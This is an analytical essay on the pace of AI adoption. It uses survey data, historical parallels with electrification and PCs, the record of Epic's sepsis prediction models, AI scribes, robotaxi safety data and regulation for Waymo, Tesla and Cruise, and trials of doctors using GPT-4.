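Generative AI still took up only 5.3% of all work hours in August 2026, though that was up from between 0.5% and 3.5% in 2024. That is an average of 13% of work time, or just over five hours a week, for each of the 40.5% of workers who use it. Since August 2024 the share of workers using AI has risen by about a fifth and hours per user by at least a quarter, assuming the researchers measured hours the same way both times.

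Workers in the same survey estimate that AI saves them time equal to 2.1% of all work hours, up from the 1.6% that Vistage reports for early 2025. People are poor judges of how much time they save, as with the lawyers' estimates.

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, St. Louis Fed, 2026) calls current adoption "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least 20% of workers use AI, but at least half of workers use it in only 40% of occupations and on fewer than 3% of job tasks. So people who do very similar work differ a lot in whether they use AI. Since people in the same occupation usually face much the same laws and consequences for a mistake, these differences are more likely to come from habit, skill or the employer than from the stakes of the job.

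### Personal computers and the ChatGPT chart

The Harvard tracker also finds that generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time the personal computer took. Census figures collected by Goldschlag, in an article for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, show that the share of employed adults using a computer at work rose from 24.6% in 1984 to 49.8% in 1997, or about 1.9 points a year. Work use of generative AI rose faster, by 3.6 points a year between August 2024 and August 2026.

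Narayanan and Kapoor have two objections to comparing the spread of AI and PCs by counting users. PCs were expensive and a chatbot can be free, so buying a PC took more commitment than opening a web page. User counts also ignore how long people use the technology. They think it "quite possible" that AI has spread much more slowly than PCs once you account for this, but they give no figure for the hours people spent on early PCs, so this remains a conjecture.

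The objection about price seems weaker. Correcting for price makes sense if you want to know whether people have become quicker to change their habits. But AI spreads partly because it is cheap, so an estimate of how fast it will spread should include the effect of price.

*AI as Normal Technology* is more convincing when it criticises the chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months, far faster than other famous products. It points out that Facebook, Instagram and Twitter are nearly useless until your friends join, so they start slowly. Spotify was invitation-only at first, and Netflix began with few titles and charged a subscription. Pokémon Go and Threads grew as fast as ChatGPT or faster, and Threads turned out to be "something of a dud". Two months is also too short for anyone to reorganise their work.

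The slowdown reported after those two months didn't last, since OpenAI was claiming 800 million regular users by January 2026. The first two months proved little, and the next three years are much better evidence for the view that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace than the chart its supporters like to share.

Those who expect fast adoption can answer the measure of hours with Alexander's point that a minute can matter more than a month. Spending might be a better guide than time. Five large technology companies spent $412 billion on capital investment in 2025, about 1.3% of American GDP, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). Sellers spend this money in the hope of demand, however, and such hopes can be disappointed, as some railway investors found. Customer spending would be better evidence, but Allen warns that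 much of it could come from heavy use in a few areas such as software engineering. Fast-growing revenue would then mean that the boldest users were using far more AI, without showing that hospitals had started to use it.

### Dynamos

Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent for slow diffusion comes from Paul David, an economic historian who studied why electricity did little for factories at first. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, dynamos (electric generators) were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

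A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a system of shafts and belts, and each machine had to stand where a belt could reach it. Owners who switched to electricity often just replaced the engine with a big motor and kept the shafts and layout, so they gained little. The large gains came when they gave machines their own motors and could arrange the floor in the order of the work, as on a production line. Firms in many industries had to learn by experiment how to run such a factory, and they ended up giving workers more autonomy and changing how they hired and trained them. According to Goldschlag, electric motors took 45 years from their first use in a factory to supply 78% of capacity.

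Software needs no new building, which removes one big cause of the delay. A factory owner in 1900 had reason to wait until the old plant wore out, whereas an insurer can change its procedures next month. But a firm still has to work out better procedures, and most have barely begun. Most AI-using businesses in North Carolina's figures have not changed how they operate in order to use it, much like the factory owners who replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the belts. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives, and nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years.

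Bonney and colleagues found some evidence that AI's effects on a firm depend on reorganising. Firms that used AI in more functions and invested more in changing their operations performed better commercially, and were more likely to report cutting staff because of AI. After controlling for both factors, the researchers found no significant link between workers' use of AI for individual tasks and staff cuts. The study can't show whether the changes improved performance, since a thriving firm has more money to spend on change.

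Computers are a closer match for AI than dynamos because offices could install them without changing the layout of their buildings. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (2026), a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, estimates that about 13 years passed between Robert Solow's joke that computers were absent from the productivity statistics and a consensus on their effect. That is about a third of the wait for electricity. If AI follows the same path as computers, those who expect it to spread slowly would be right about years of disappointment, but wrong if they expected four decades of it.

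David's story also has little to do with safety. Factory owners were slow to electrify because a better factory was hard to invent, not because they feared electric shocks. The same difficulty applies to an advertising agency as much as to a hospital. Electrification is therefore a reason to expect AI adoption to take a long time everywhere, but not by itself a reason to expect it to take longer in medicine. The case for a longer delay in medicine needs the further argument that a redesigned hospital would have to let AI do some steps unchecked, which makes reliability a problem.

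### How earlier forecasts turned out

Long-range forecasts of adoption are scarce, and nobody can check Alexander's estimate of the diffusion gap until AGI exists. The Census Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months, and their answers have been the best short-range forecasts.

Firms at first overestimated how quickly they would adopt AI. In early 2024, as Fortune (2024) reported, 5.4% of firms used AI to produce goods or services, and the survey pointed to 6.6% by early autumn. Allen's growth figures imply that the rate that September was only about 5.7%. Firms' forecasts then improved. At the start of 2025, about 9% expected to be using AI within six months, and by the end of June about that share were. Goldschlag found that firms' answers had also anticipated the faster growth that began early that year. More recently, firms have slightly underestimated their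 adoption. Between December 2025 and May 2026, no more than 23% expected to use AI within six months, but by early October 24.6% did.

Observers who looked for signs of a stall in the same survey did worse. In September 2025 Apollo Global Management, an investment firm, published a chart that appeared to show AI use falling at large companies. That November, Conversable Economist (2025), an economics blog, repeated a headline from *The Economist* about "flatlining business adoption". Over the next 11 months, with the wording of the survey question unchanged, the share of American firms using AI rose from 17.3% to 24.6%. If it kept rising at that speed, half of American firms would use AI by about the end of 2029. That projection assumes a linear trend from less than a year of data, and it doesn't cover how much firms would use AI or for what.

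The next round of forecasts will be harder to check because the Census Bureau has changed its survey question. Since 19 October 2026, because of an executive order, it has asked firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". In the first survey with the new wording, the rate for all firms fell from 24.6% to 24.2%, while the rate for health care fell from 27.6% to 24.6%. The health care drop may be noise, since sector figures have standard errors of one to three points. The new wording may also have made some health care firms less willing to report tools they would have called AI, such as billing software.

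## What hospitals have formally put into service

A hospital that writes its adverts with ChatGPT and one that relies on software to spot sepsis give the Census Bureau the same answer about whether they use AI, so the histories of particular tools show more about how AI enters medical care. Narayanan and Kapoor base much of their case for slow diffusion in risky fields on their collection of about 50 predictive systems and on the history of a sepsis alarm made by Epic, one of the largest American suppliers of electronic health records.

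### How the list of 50 came about

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) counted 47 systems that used machine learning, predicted a future outcome and led to a decision about an individual. COMPAS, which estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again or miss a court date, meets all three conditions. PredPol does not, because it sends police to places and makes no decisions about individuals. Software that grades essays by imitating human graders doesn't count either, because it doesn't predict a future outcome.

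The researchers looked for examples in the top 100 *New York Times* search results for "algorithm", a page of results from the news site Rest of World, papers from a large machine-learning conference, and descriptions of datasets and prize contests on the data-science website Kaggle. They reviewed 387 sources in all. An application could qualify if it was in use, had a Kaggle dataset or contest, or had only been suggested in an academic paper. The paper therefore calls the 47 examples "potential", though the newsletter AI as Normal Technology calls them "real-world applications". This kind of search finds algorithms that interest journalists and contest organisers, and it may miss routine ones that hospitals use every day.

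The definition also leaves out most of the AI that people now argue about. A program that learns to read scans from radiologists' past verdicts falls outside the list because it imitates human judgment. A chatbot that answers a doctor's question is also excluded. The researchers first compiled the list in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and reviewed it again in February 2023. Unsurprisingly, it contains no transformers, and their absence is weak evidence about hospitals in 2026. Alexander's complaint that the evidence is dated is partly justified here.

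The paper describes these systems as widely deployed, which is a bigger problem for the view that safety concerns will slow adoption. It was written to show that institutions had put them into service without good reason to trust them. Upstart, a lender, claimed that 73% of its loans were fully automated. SCOR, which sells a life-insurance tool called Velogica, claimed that humans assessed fewer than 5% of applications. These are sales claims, but they describe decisions that can deny someone a loan or leave a family uninsured, and the firms don't sound hesitant about automating them. The list shows that institutions often use old methods for risky decisions, but not that they are careful about when to use those methods.

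One company in the paper does behave as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. FICO, which produces American credit scores, found that complex models beat regression only slightly, and it kept regression because people could interpret it. FICO gave up very little accuracy, so a case where the complex model was much more accurate would be a better test of caution. The sepsis alarm eventually became such a case.

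### An alarm that followed the doctor

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2017 or 2018 (accounts differ). It gave hospital patients a score from 0 to 100, updated every 15 or 20 minutes. A high enough score set off an alert. Epic reported an AUC, or area under the curve, of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

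Hundreds of American hospitals had already installed a sepsis alarm when *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. The alarm missed 1,709 of them, or 67%, according to a summary by the NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute. It went off in 18% of all stays, and only about one in eight of those involved sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63.

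University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains the gap. Epic had dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and prescribes antibiotics, the patient's score jumps at 12:20, and the patient meets the formal criteria at 1:00. The alarm counts as having predicted sepsis 40 minutes early, even though the doctor was already treating it.

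Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered, using 77,582 stays at Michigan. They began with all of the alarm's predictions and then excluded those that came too late to help:

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
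| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Some of the fall is expected, because the model has fewer test results early in a stay. But before doctors had acted, the alarm did slightly worse than chance. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors ordered a treatment or test for sepsis before the patient met the criteria, so a useful warning would have had to come before those orders.

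In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor use the episode to argue that such errors are hard to catch in complex models with unconstrained inputs. But the first version of the tool was a penalised logistic regression, closely related to the simple models that dominate their list. Its main faults seem to have been a bad input and a bad definition of sepsis, either of which can spoil a simple model too. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that the antibiotic order would not be available in live use. It was available, but only after the doctor had written it, when the alert had little to add. Their broader point about testing holds up well, because Epic validated the tool and missed the problem, which outsiders exposed only after hospitals were using it.

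Epic disputed the Michigan findings, saying the researchers had not accounted for the tuning a hospital needs to do before switching the tool on, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Across studies, AUCs in outside tests ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes a study in which patients whose doctors received the alerts got antibiotics sooner and spent fewer days in hospital. An alarm that predicts poorly may still be useful, since even a late alert could prompt a busy doctor to act on a suspicion.

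### The second version

Epic released a new sepsis model in November 2022. It uses the current international definition of sepsis. Epic said this definition didn't exist when it built the original model, according to a statement quoted by Becker's Hospital Review. The new model also replaces the original's regression with gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Hospitals can train the model on their own past patients before using it.

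Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared both versions on 227,091 patient visits in four American health systems. The new one was better at every site. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The researchers set the threshold at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases, which gave these results for the new version:

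| Health system | Study period began | AUC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases with no usable early score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon Health & Science University | August 2023 | 0.85 | 26% | 15% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | October 2023 | 0.92 | 20% | 20% |
| Emory, Atlanta | August 2024 | 0.90 | 25% | 10% |
| University of Michigan | November 2024 | 0.82 | 13% | 30% |

The last column matters because the accuracy figures exclude those patients. The model can't score anyone reliably in the first hour without a blood count, and nearly a third of sepsis patients at Michigan met the criteria in that hour without having had one.

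Even with an AUC of 0.92, most alarms are false because sepsis is rare. Of every 1,000 patients in MetroHealth's analysis, about 18 had sepsis. An alarm that catches 60% of them finds 11, but it also goes off for roughly 4% of the other 982, or 39 patients, so staff have to check about 50 people to find those 11. Kamran and colleagues mention earlier work suggesting that alerts might need to be right 60% of the time to strike a useful balance between warnings and fatigue, but all four sites were below 30%.

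The new version does much better on the test that the old one failed. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before doctors ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test, a blood test used to assess possible sepsis, the AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. But doctors saw the new alerts during the study, and an alert might have led them to order cultures and antibiotics. The researchers used those orders to decide who had sepsis, so the alerts could have caused some predictions to be counted as correct. The rate of sepsis stayed in line with past years, which makes this less likely. The researchers did not measure whether fewer patients died.

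Statisticians developed gradient boosting, the new model's method, around 2000, so it took about two decades to reach this product. That fits the claim that adoption in risky fields lags far behind invention. But hospitals accepted the new model despite its complexity. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals, roughly one in eight in America, were using it.

### Nine hospitals that tested first

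Mass General Brigham, a large health system in Massachusetts, was more careful with the same software. Its staff matched the model's inputs to the health system's own records and trained the model on about 250,000 patient visits from early 2023. From March to August 2024, the model scored adult patients in nine hospitals every 15 minutes, but clinicians did not see the scores. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, April 2026) reports the results and describes this test as a step to take before considering clinical use.

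The silent run covered 198,494 visits. With the threshold set to balance missed cases against false alarms, the model flagged 82% of patients with sepsis and 19% of those without it. Across the nine hospitals, that is about 29 correct alarms and 220 false ones a day. In live use, someone would have to check every alarm, and a hospital needs to decide who before it switches the system on.

The study also found that the model's quality depended on the definition of sepsis, which a hospital has to choose. It compared three standard definitions, used for research, hospital quality reporting and public-health monitoring. Depending on the definition, the number of sepsis cases in the same visits ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, and the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94.

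Two of the nine were critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly serve rural areas. Together they had 102 cases in five and a half months under the broadest definition, and 19 under the definition based on quality reporting. A small hospital testing the model alone could need years to learn whether it worked there. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this kind of safety delay, and better software would shorten it only a little.

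### Scribes

Hospitals have taken up ambient scribes much more easily. These programs listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, which the doctor can correct before signing. *The Opportunity Cost of Market Narratives in Health Care AI* (2026), a commentary from the National Academy of Medicine, cites two studies that together cover more than 2.5 million uses, the larger over about a year. The research found that doctors saved about 20 minutes a day and had measurably less burnout.

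Hospitals have formally deployed generative AI scribes faster than the slow side's examples would suggest. This fits Alexander's argument that AI that works in ordinary language needs little preparation. It is also consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because a scribe leaves the treatment decision with the doctor, who was in the room and knows what the patient said. The commentary describes the savings as valuable but calls scribes the automation of a clerical task.

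AI scribes can cause harm. If a draft leaves out an allergy and a tired doctor signs it, the next doctor may prescribe the wrong drug. But checking a draft is quick, and the doctor who checks it gets the benefit. With the sepsis alarm, nurses and doctors answer several false alerts for each real one, and any benefit goes to the patient. Hospitals would probably adopt scribes faster even if the two tools were equally dangerous.

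### Where the time went

Safety concerns did little to delay the first sepsis alarm. It was built into the record software that hospitals already used, so they had no separate system to connect, and it reached hundreds of them within about four years. Concern for patients helped it spread. Wong and colleagues attribute the broad adoption of such tools to clinical guidelines that strongly recommend screening for sepsis. Dutta and colleagues report that each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% rise in deaths, and American quality measures encourage hospitals to treat early. Under this pressure, health systems commonly installed alarms without testing them on their own patients.

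Integration with hospitals' existing software seems to have mattered more than accuracy in the adoption of sepsis models. Wong and colleagues note that several rival models, including a deep-learning one called COMPOSER, have reported better results than even Epic's new version, though nobody has run them all on the same patients, so the ranking is uncertain. Yet Epic's model is perhaps the most widely used machine-learning model in health care, most likely because so many hospitals already keep their records in Epic's software.

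Safety testing took up more of the time when hospitals replaced the alarm. The four systems that Wong and colleagues studied began using the new version nine months to two years after its release. All four already had the old alarm and did not change how staff responded, so new procedures can't explain the wait. Local training and ordinary scheduling probably explain much of it.

At Mass General Brigham, 41 months passed between the new version's release and the published results. The silent run took about five and a half of them, or an eighth. Counting everything from the start of the run to publication as caution raises the share to three-fifths, but that includes the time spent writing and reviewing a paper. Safety testing therefore explains between an eighth and three-fifths of the delay at an unusually careful institution. The rest went to fitting the model to local records and to other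 work ahead of it in the queue.

Spending and staffing are harder to trace. The National Academy of Medicine commentary cites a survey of chief executives across industries, who reported that only 25% of their AI projects had delivered the expected returns and 16% had spread throughout the company. If hospitals are similar, many tools stall because they don't deliver the expected returns. The commentary also questions whether hospitals monitor their existing tools closely, and states that few can name the drop in performance that would make them reassess one.

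Epic has stopped selling the original one-size-fits-all alarm, according to Wang and colleagues. More than 100 organisations were still using it in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study and nearly three years after the release of a better replacement. If fear of errors had been setting the pace, they would have had good reason to switch.

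## Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a good test of whether safety concerns set the pace of AI adoption, because driving has the longest record of any high-stakes domain in which AI acts without a person approving each decision. Their failures also happen on public streets, often in front of people who can film them, whereas a hospital can run a poor sepsis alarm for years without anyone outside noticing.

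In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that driverless cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited each round of testing to being only somewhat larger than the last. They must be counting from before today's companies existed, perhaps from 2004, when the American military began holding desert races for driverless vehicles.

### Waymo since 2009

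Waymo, the market leader, began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. A blind man rode alone in one of its cars in Austin in 2015. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020, in Phoenix, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. San Francisco followed in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a small scale, Austin in 2024. By September 2026 Waymo served 14 cities, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026).

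Weekly rides grew much faster than the number of cities:

| Date | Waymo rides per week |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | 10,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 |
| May 2026 | 500,000 |

The first two figures come from eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, which suggested that Waymo would probably reach a million weekly rides by early 2026 if rides kept doubling about every five months. Instead, the next doubling took roughly a year, judging by the 500,000 weekly rides in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026). Waymo planned to reach a million by the end of 2026, but California's official data make that look unlikely. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, puts the state's September total at about 357,000 rides a week, 50% more than a year earlier but only 8% above the previous peak in April.

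Narayanan and Kapoor's account fits the early part of this history better than the recent part. Waymo took 11 years to open in one city and four more years to reach four cities, but it then added ten in about two years. Its total driverless mileage rose from 127 million in September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025), to 271 million by June 2026, which is too fast to count as small steps.

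Waymo still accounts for a tiny share of American driving, 17 years after the project began. It drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, or 200 million a year at that rate. Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles in 2022, so Waymo's share is roughly one mile in 16,000.

### Crash rates

Waymo publishes its crashes per million miles next to an estimate for human drivers in the same areas. It counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator. The human estimate comes from police records and local mileage, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety separately studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read the crash reports and kept only crashes that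 an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police.

| Type of crash, per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death (Waymo, to June 2026) | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury (Waymo, to June 2026) | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle (Waymo, to June 2026) | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious enough to report to the police (IIHS, 2021–2024) | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

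Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, supplies the two IIHS rates.

In its safety comparisons, Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to allow for the 32% of such crashes that NHTSA thinks go unreported. Without that adjustment, its advantage over human drivers in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Its advantage also varies by location. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer reportable crashes, while Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes. Both could be right, since they cover different crashes and different years.

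The comparison also favors the cars in ways that are harder to correct. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Waymo's cars often drive empty, so a crash has fewer people to injure. This effect is large now, because nearly 48% of Waymo's miles in California last summer had no rider aboard. Waymo reasonably replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its airbag figure shows the same reduction as its injury figure. Jacobs adds that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and that the human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers. A sober, attentive driver would be a tougher standard, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive.

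Even so, only a very large error would erase these gaps. Waymo's cars were in about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, where average drivers would have had about 58.

Waymo gives no separate comparison for deaths because it hasn't driven far enough. Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles driven. A driverless fleet would have to drive about 240 million miles without killing anyone to show, with 95% confidence, that it was safer than that, and a single death would increase the distance needed. Waymos have been involved in fatal crashes. Arizona Daily Star's *Data* describes one in September 2025, in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell and was killed by another car. The worst errors are so rare that a company can measure them only after it has put a large fleet on the road, which is a problem for anyone who wants proof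 of safety first.

### Floods and traffic cones

Waymo's cars are safer than the average driver, but they have still faced restrictions. On 20 April 2026 one of its empty cars came to a flooded road, slowed down and drove on. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*, although for a robotaxi company a recall is mostly a software change. On the day of the incident, Waymo had already restricted where all of those vehicles could drive.

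A month later Waymo stopped freeway rides, just after a passenger posted a video of his Waymo speeding through a closed construction zone with police behind it. SFist's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Freeway Service After Weird Construction Zone Incident Goes Viral* (2026) quotes him saying he thought he was about to die. Waymo resumed freeway rides at the end of July. On 5 November three Waymos drove into a construction zone on a California freeway, and the next day another tried to get past police cars that were slowing traffic.

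California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo said nobody was hurt in the construction zone and no car hit anything, but it also stopped freeway rides in Arizona, Texas and Florida, where California has no authority. The most cautious regulator thus set the pace for Waymo's freeway rides nationwide.

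The earlier pause appears to have reduced Waymo's ridership. Hubbard calculates that Waymo gave about 288,000 rides a week in California in July and August, 9% fewer than in June. In September, as freeway service was returning, weekly rides were 24% above the July and August level. Hubbard can't rule out other causes, such as the summer holidays.

This is fairly strong evidence that safety concerns slow AI where it acts alone. But they closed only one kind of road to the cars, which kept running on city streets.

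### Tesla

Since 2015 Tesla, the carmaker run by Elon Musk, has sold ordinary owners software that steers, accelerates and brakes while they watch the road, first as Autopilot and later also as Full Self-Driving. This is Level 2 automation, which needs a human supervisor at all times, while Waymo's Level 4 system needs none within its operating area. IIHS warns that drivers' attention drifts because watching a machine drive is monotonous, and that many drivers trust these systems too much.

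Regulators have intervened repeatedly. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States after NHTSA found that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla's remedy was another software update, and owners kept using Autopilot. UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* reports that in October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into whether Full Self-Driving ran red lights and drove in the wrong lane. NHTSA is now considering a petition about robotaxis in school zones, based on three videos and four reported incidents, none of which involved a crash.

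Tesla's driverless taxis began carrying customers in Austin in June 2025. Musk said that year the service would be available to half the American population by the start of 2026, the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe* (2026) reports. In September 2026 it covered parts of Texas and Florida, according to Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors*, and NHTSA estimated the fleet at about 1,000 vehicles, roughly a quarter of the number Waymo had recalled in May.

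That month Tesla launched the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, but a vehicle that doesn't meet federal standards needs an exemption. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, obtained one for a similar vehicle. Tesla instead certified the Cybercab itself and put it on the road. Protos' *Tesla drops 6% as Cybercab faces federal audit* calls this "the bolder route". Within a day, NHTSA opened an audit, which is not an accusation of wrongdoing.

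Tesla put AI into millions of cars while Waymo had a few thousand, but only with a human responsible for every mile. Waymo, the more cautious company, is well ahead in cars that nobody supervises. Regulation may not be the reason, since the companies also use different sensors. Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo also uses radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. But the pattern resembles the one among doctors, who quickly took up chatbots for advice and have barely begun to hand over decisions.

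### Cruise

In 2023 Waymo's closest rival was Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. That August California allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Within days, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the Department of Motor Vehicles had Cruise halve its fleet.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran into her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about six metres. Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise halted its driverless rides nationwide and its chief executive resigned. The company later admitted submitting a false report to federal regulators. In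 December 2024 General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis.

Cruise, an aggressive company, was therefore removed, but partly for what it told regulators about the accident. It isn't clear that its cars were more dangerous than Waymo's. IIHS counted 50 reportable crashes for Cruise and 89 for Waymo, including those with a human supervising, but Cruise didn't publish its mileage, so outsiders couldn't calculate its crash rate.

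The Cruise scandal didn't stop the rest of the industry either. Waymo's weekly rides rose 25-fold between May 2023 and April 2025, a period that includes Cruise's suspension. Waymo might have grown even faster without the suspension, but this case gives little support to the worry that one reckless adopter will set everyone back.

Tesla has survived a decade of investigations that might have shut down a company in Cruise's position. Cruise needed permits to carry passengers in San Francisco, and a single department could withdraw them. Tesla sold its software directly to drivers and launched its robotaxis in Texas, where the rules were much lighter. Aggressive adopters seem to last longer where they don't need anyone's permission, which is similar to Alexander's point about chatbots.

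### Would a better learner need so long?

The AI Futures Project compares driverless cars with teenage learners and blames the cars' slow progress on poor data efficiency, meaning that they learn too little from each example. It treats data efficiency as a numerical input to a forecast and expects it to improve as AI gets better at research.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project blog who has taught adults to ride motorcycles doubted that efficient learning fully explains how quickly people learn to drive. To turn right on a motorcycle, you briefly push the handlebars left. Instructors don't teach this, but students do it automatically when told to look where they want to go. The commenter suspected that people already have most of the necessary skill, perhaps from evolution, and learn only how to apply it to a new machine. A 17-year-old learner has also spent 17 years watching how things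 move and how people behave.

Someone replying in the same thread accepted that people start with relevant skills, but saw no reason why AI couldn't too. They argued that by the thousandth task, a learner can transfer a lot from the other 999, so a general system that had already learned to walk in a robot body might learn to drive as quickly as a teenager does. The original commenter agreed that this could happen once AI had basic motor skills.

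Waymo's trouble with construction zones suggests the AI Futures Project is right about the cause. The company says its cars get through more than 10,000 of these zones a day, yet some still drove into closed ones months after a pause meant to fix the problem. A new human driver would probably know to stay out, even without having seen that arrangement of cones before. A system with more general understanding might need far fewer examples. But after 271 million miles, Waymo still can't show how its cars' death rate compares with that of human drivers, and a system that learned faster would still have to drive the miles needed for that comparison.

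### What carries over to medicine and law

Regulators permit driverless cars place by place. California approved Waymo's expansion into 18 counties in August 2026 and barred it from the freeways three months later. States license doctors and lawyers, but they don't license the chatbot on a doctor's phone, and no official can switch off that chatbot in one county. A hospital's approved software is easier to control, so the history of robotaxis is a better guide to how institutions deploy AI than to how people use it informally.

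Crashes are also unusually easy to see and count. Riders film them, sensors record them, and companies have to report them. Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* mentions a CNN analysis that found hundreds of alleged dangerous manoeuvres by robotaxis. Harm from a bad answer about a drug is harder to spot, because the patient might have got worse anyway. Public anger is therefore likely to slow AI less in medicine than on the roads, even if medical AI does more harm. Medical AI will also be harder to prove safe, because hospitals have no measure of their doctors' judgment comparable to crashes per million miles.

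Robotaxis have spread slowly partly because of the cost of a fleet. Waymo has to buy, charge and clean every car it adds, while a chatbot company can serve another million lawyers without any vehicles, so it would be a mistake to expect the same delay for software.

Waymo's cars can also stop for remote assistance, which they did about 162,000 times in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about once every 200 miles. When a car's software is uncertain, the car can usually stop and wait, so Waymo can run it without a driver long before it can handle every situation. Medicine and law have plenty of people who could help an AI system, but the system has to detect when it needs them. The most accurate agent on Princeton's reliability tracker was barely better than chance at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

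## Experiments on using and trusting AI

Medicine and law have no equivalent of a crash rate, so researchers measure the effect of AI by experiment. They give AI to some professionals and not to others, usually at random, and compare their work. Most of these experiments use written cases, called vignettes, instead of real patients. In other experiments, researchers deliberately give doctors wrong advice, or ask colleagues and mock jurors to judge a doctor who used AI.

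### Doctors with and without GPT-4

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six difficult cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Half could use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, as well as their usual references, while the other half had only the references. Graders who didn't know who had used GPT-4 scored the reasoning as well as the final diagnosis. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone, with a prompt the researchers had refined, scored 92%.

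Fourteen of the 50 doctors had used a chatbot no more than once, so some may have asked poor questions. Others may have dismissed a correct answer because it contradicted their first impression. The trial did not test either explanation. Goh and colleagues warned against using the model's 92% score to argue for diagnosis without doctors, because clinicians had already selected and written up the relevant facts for the model.

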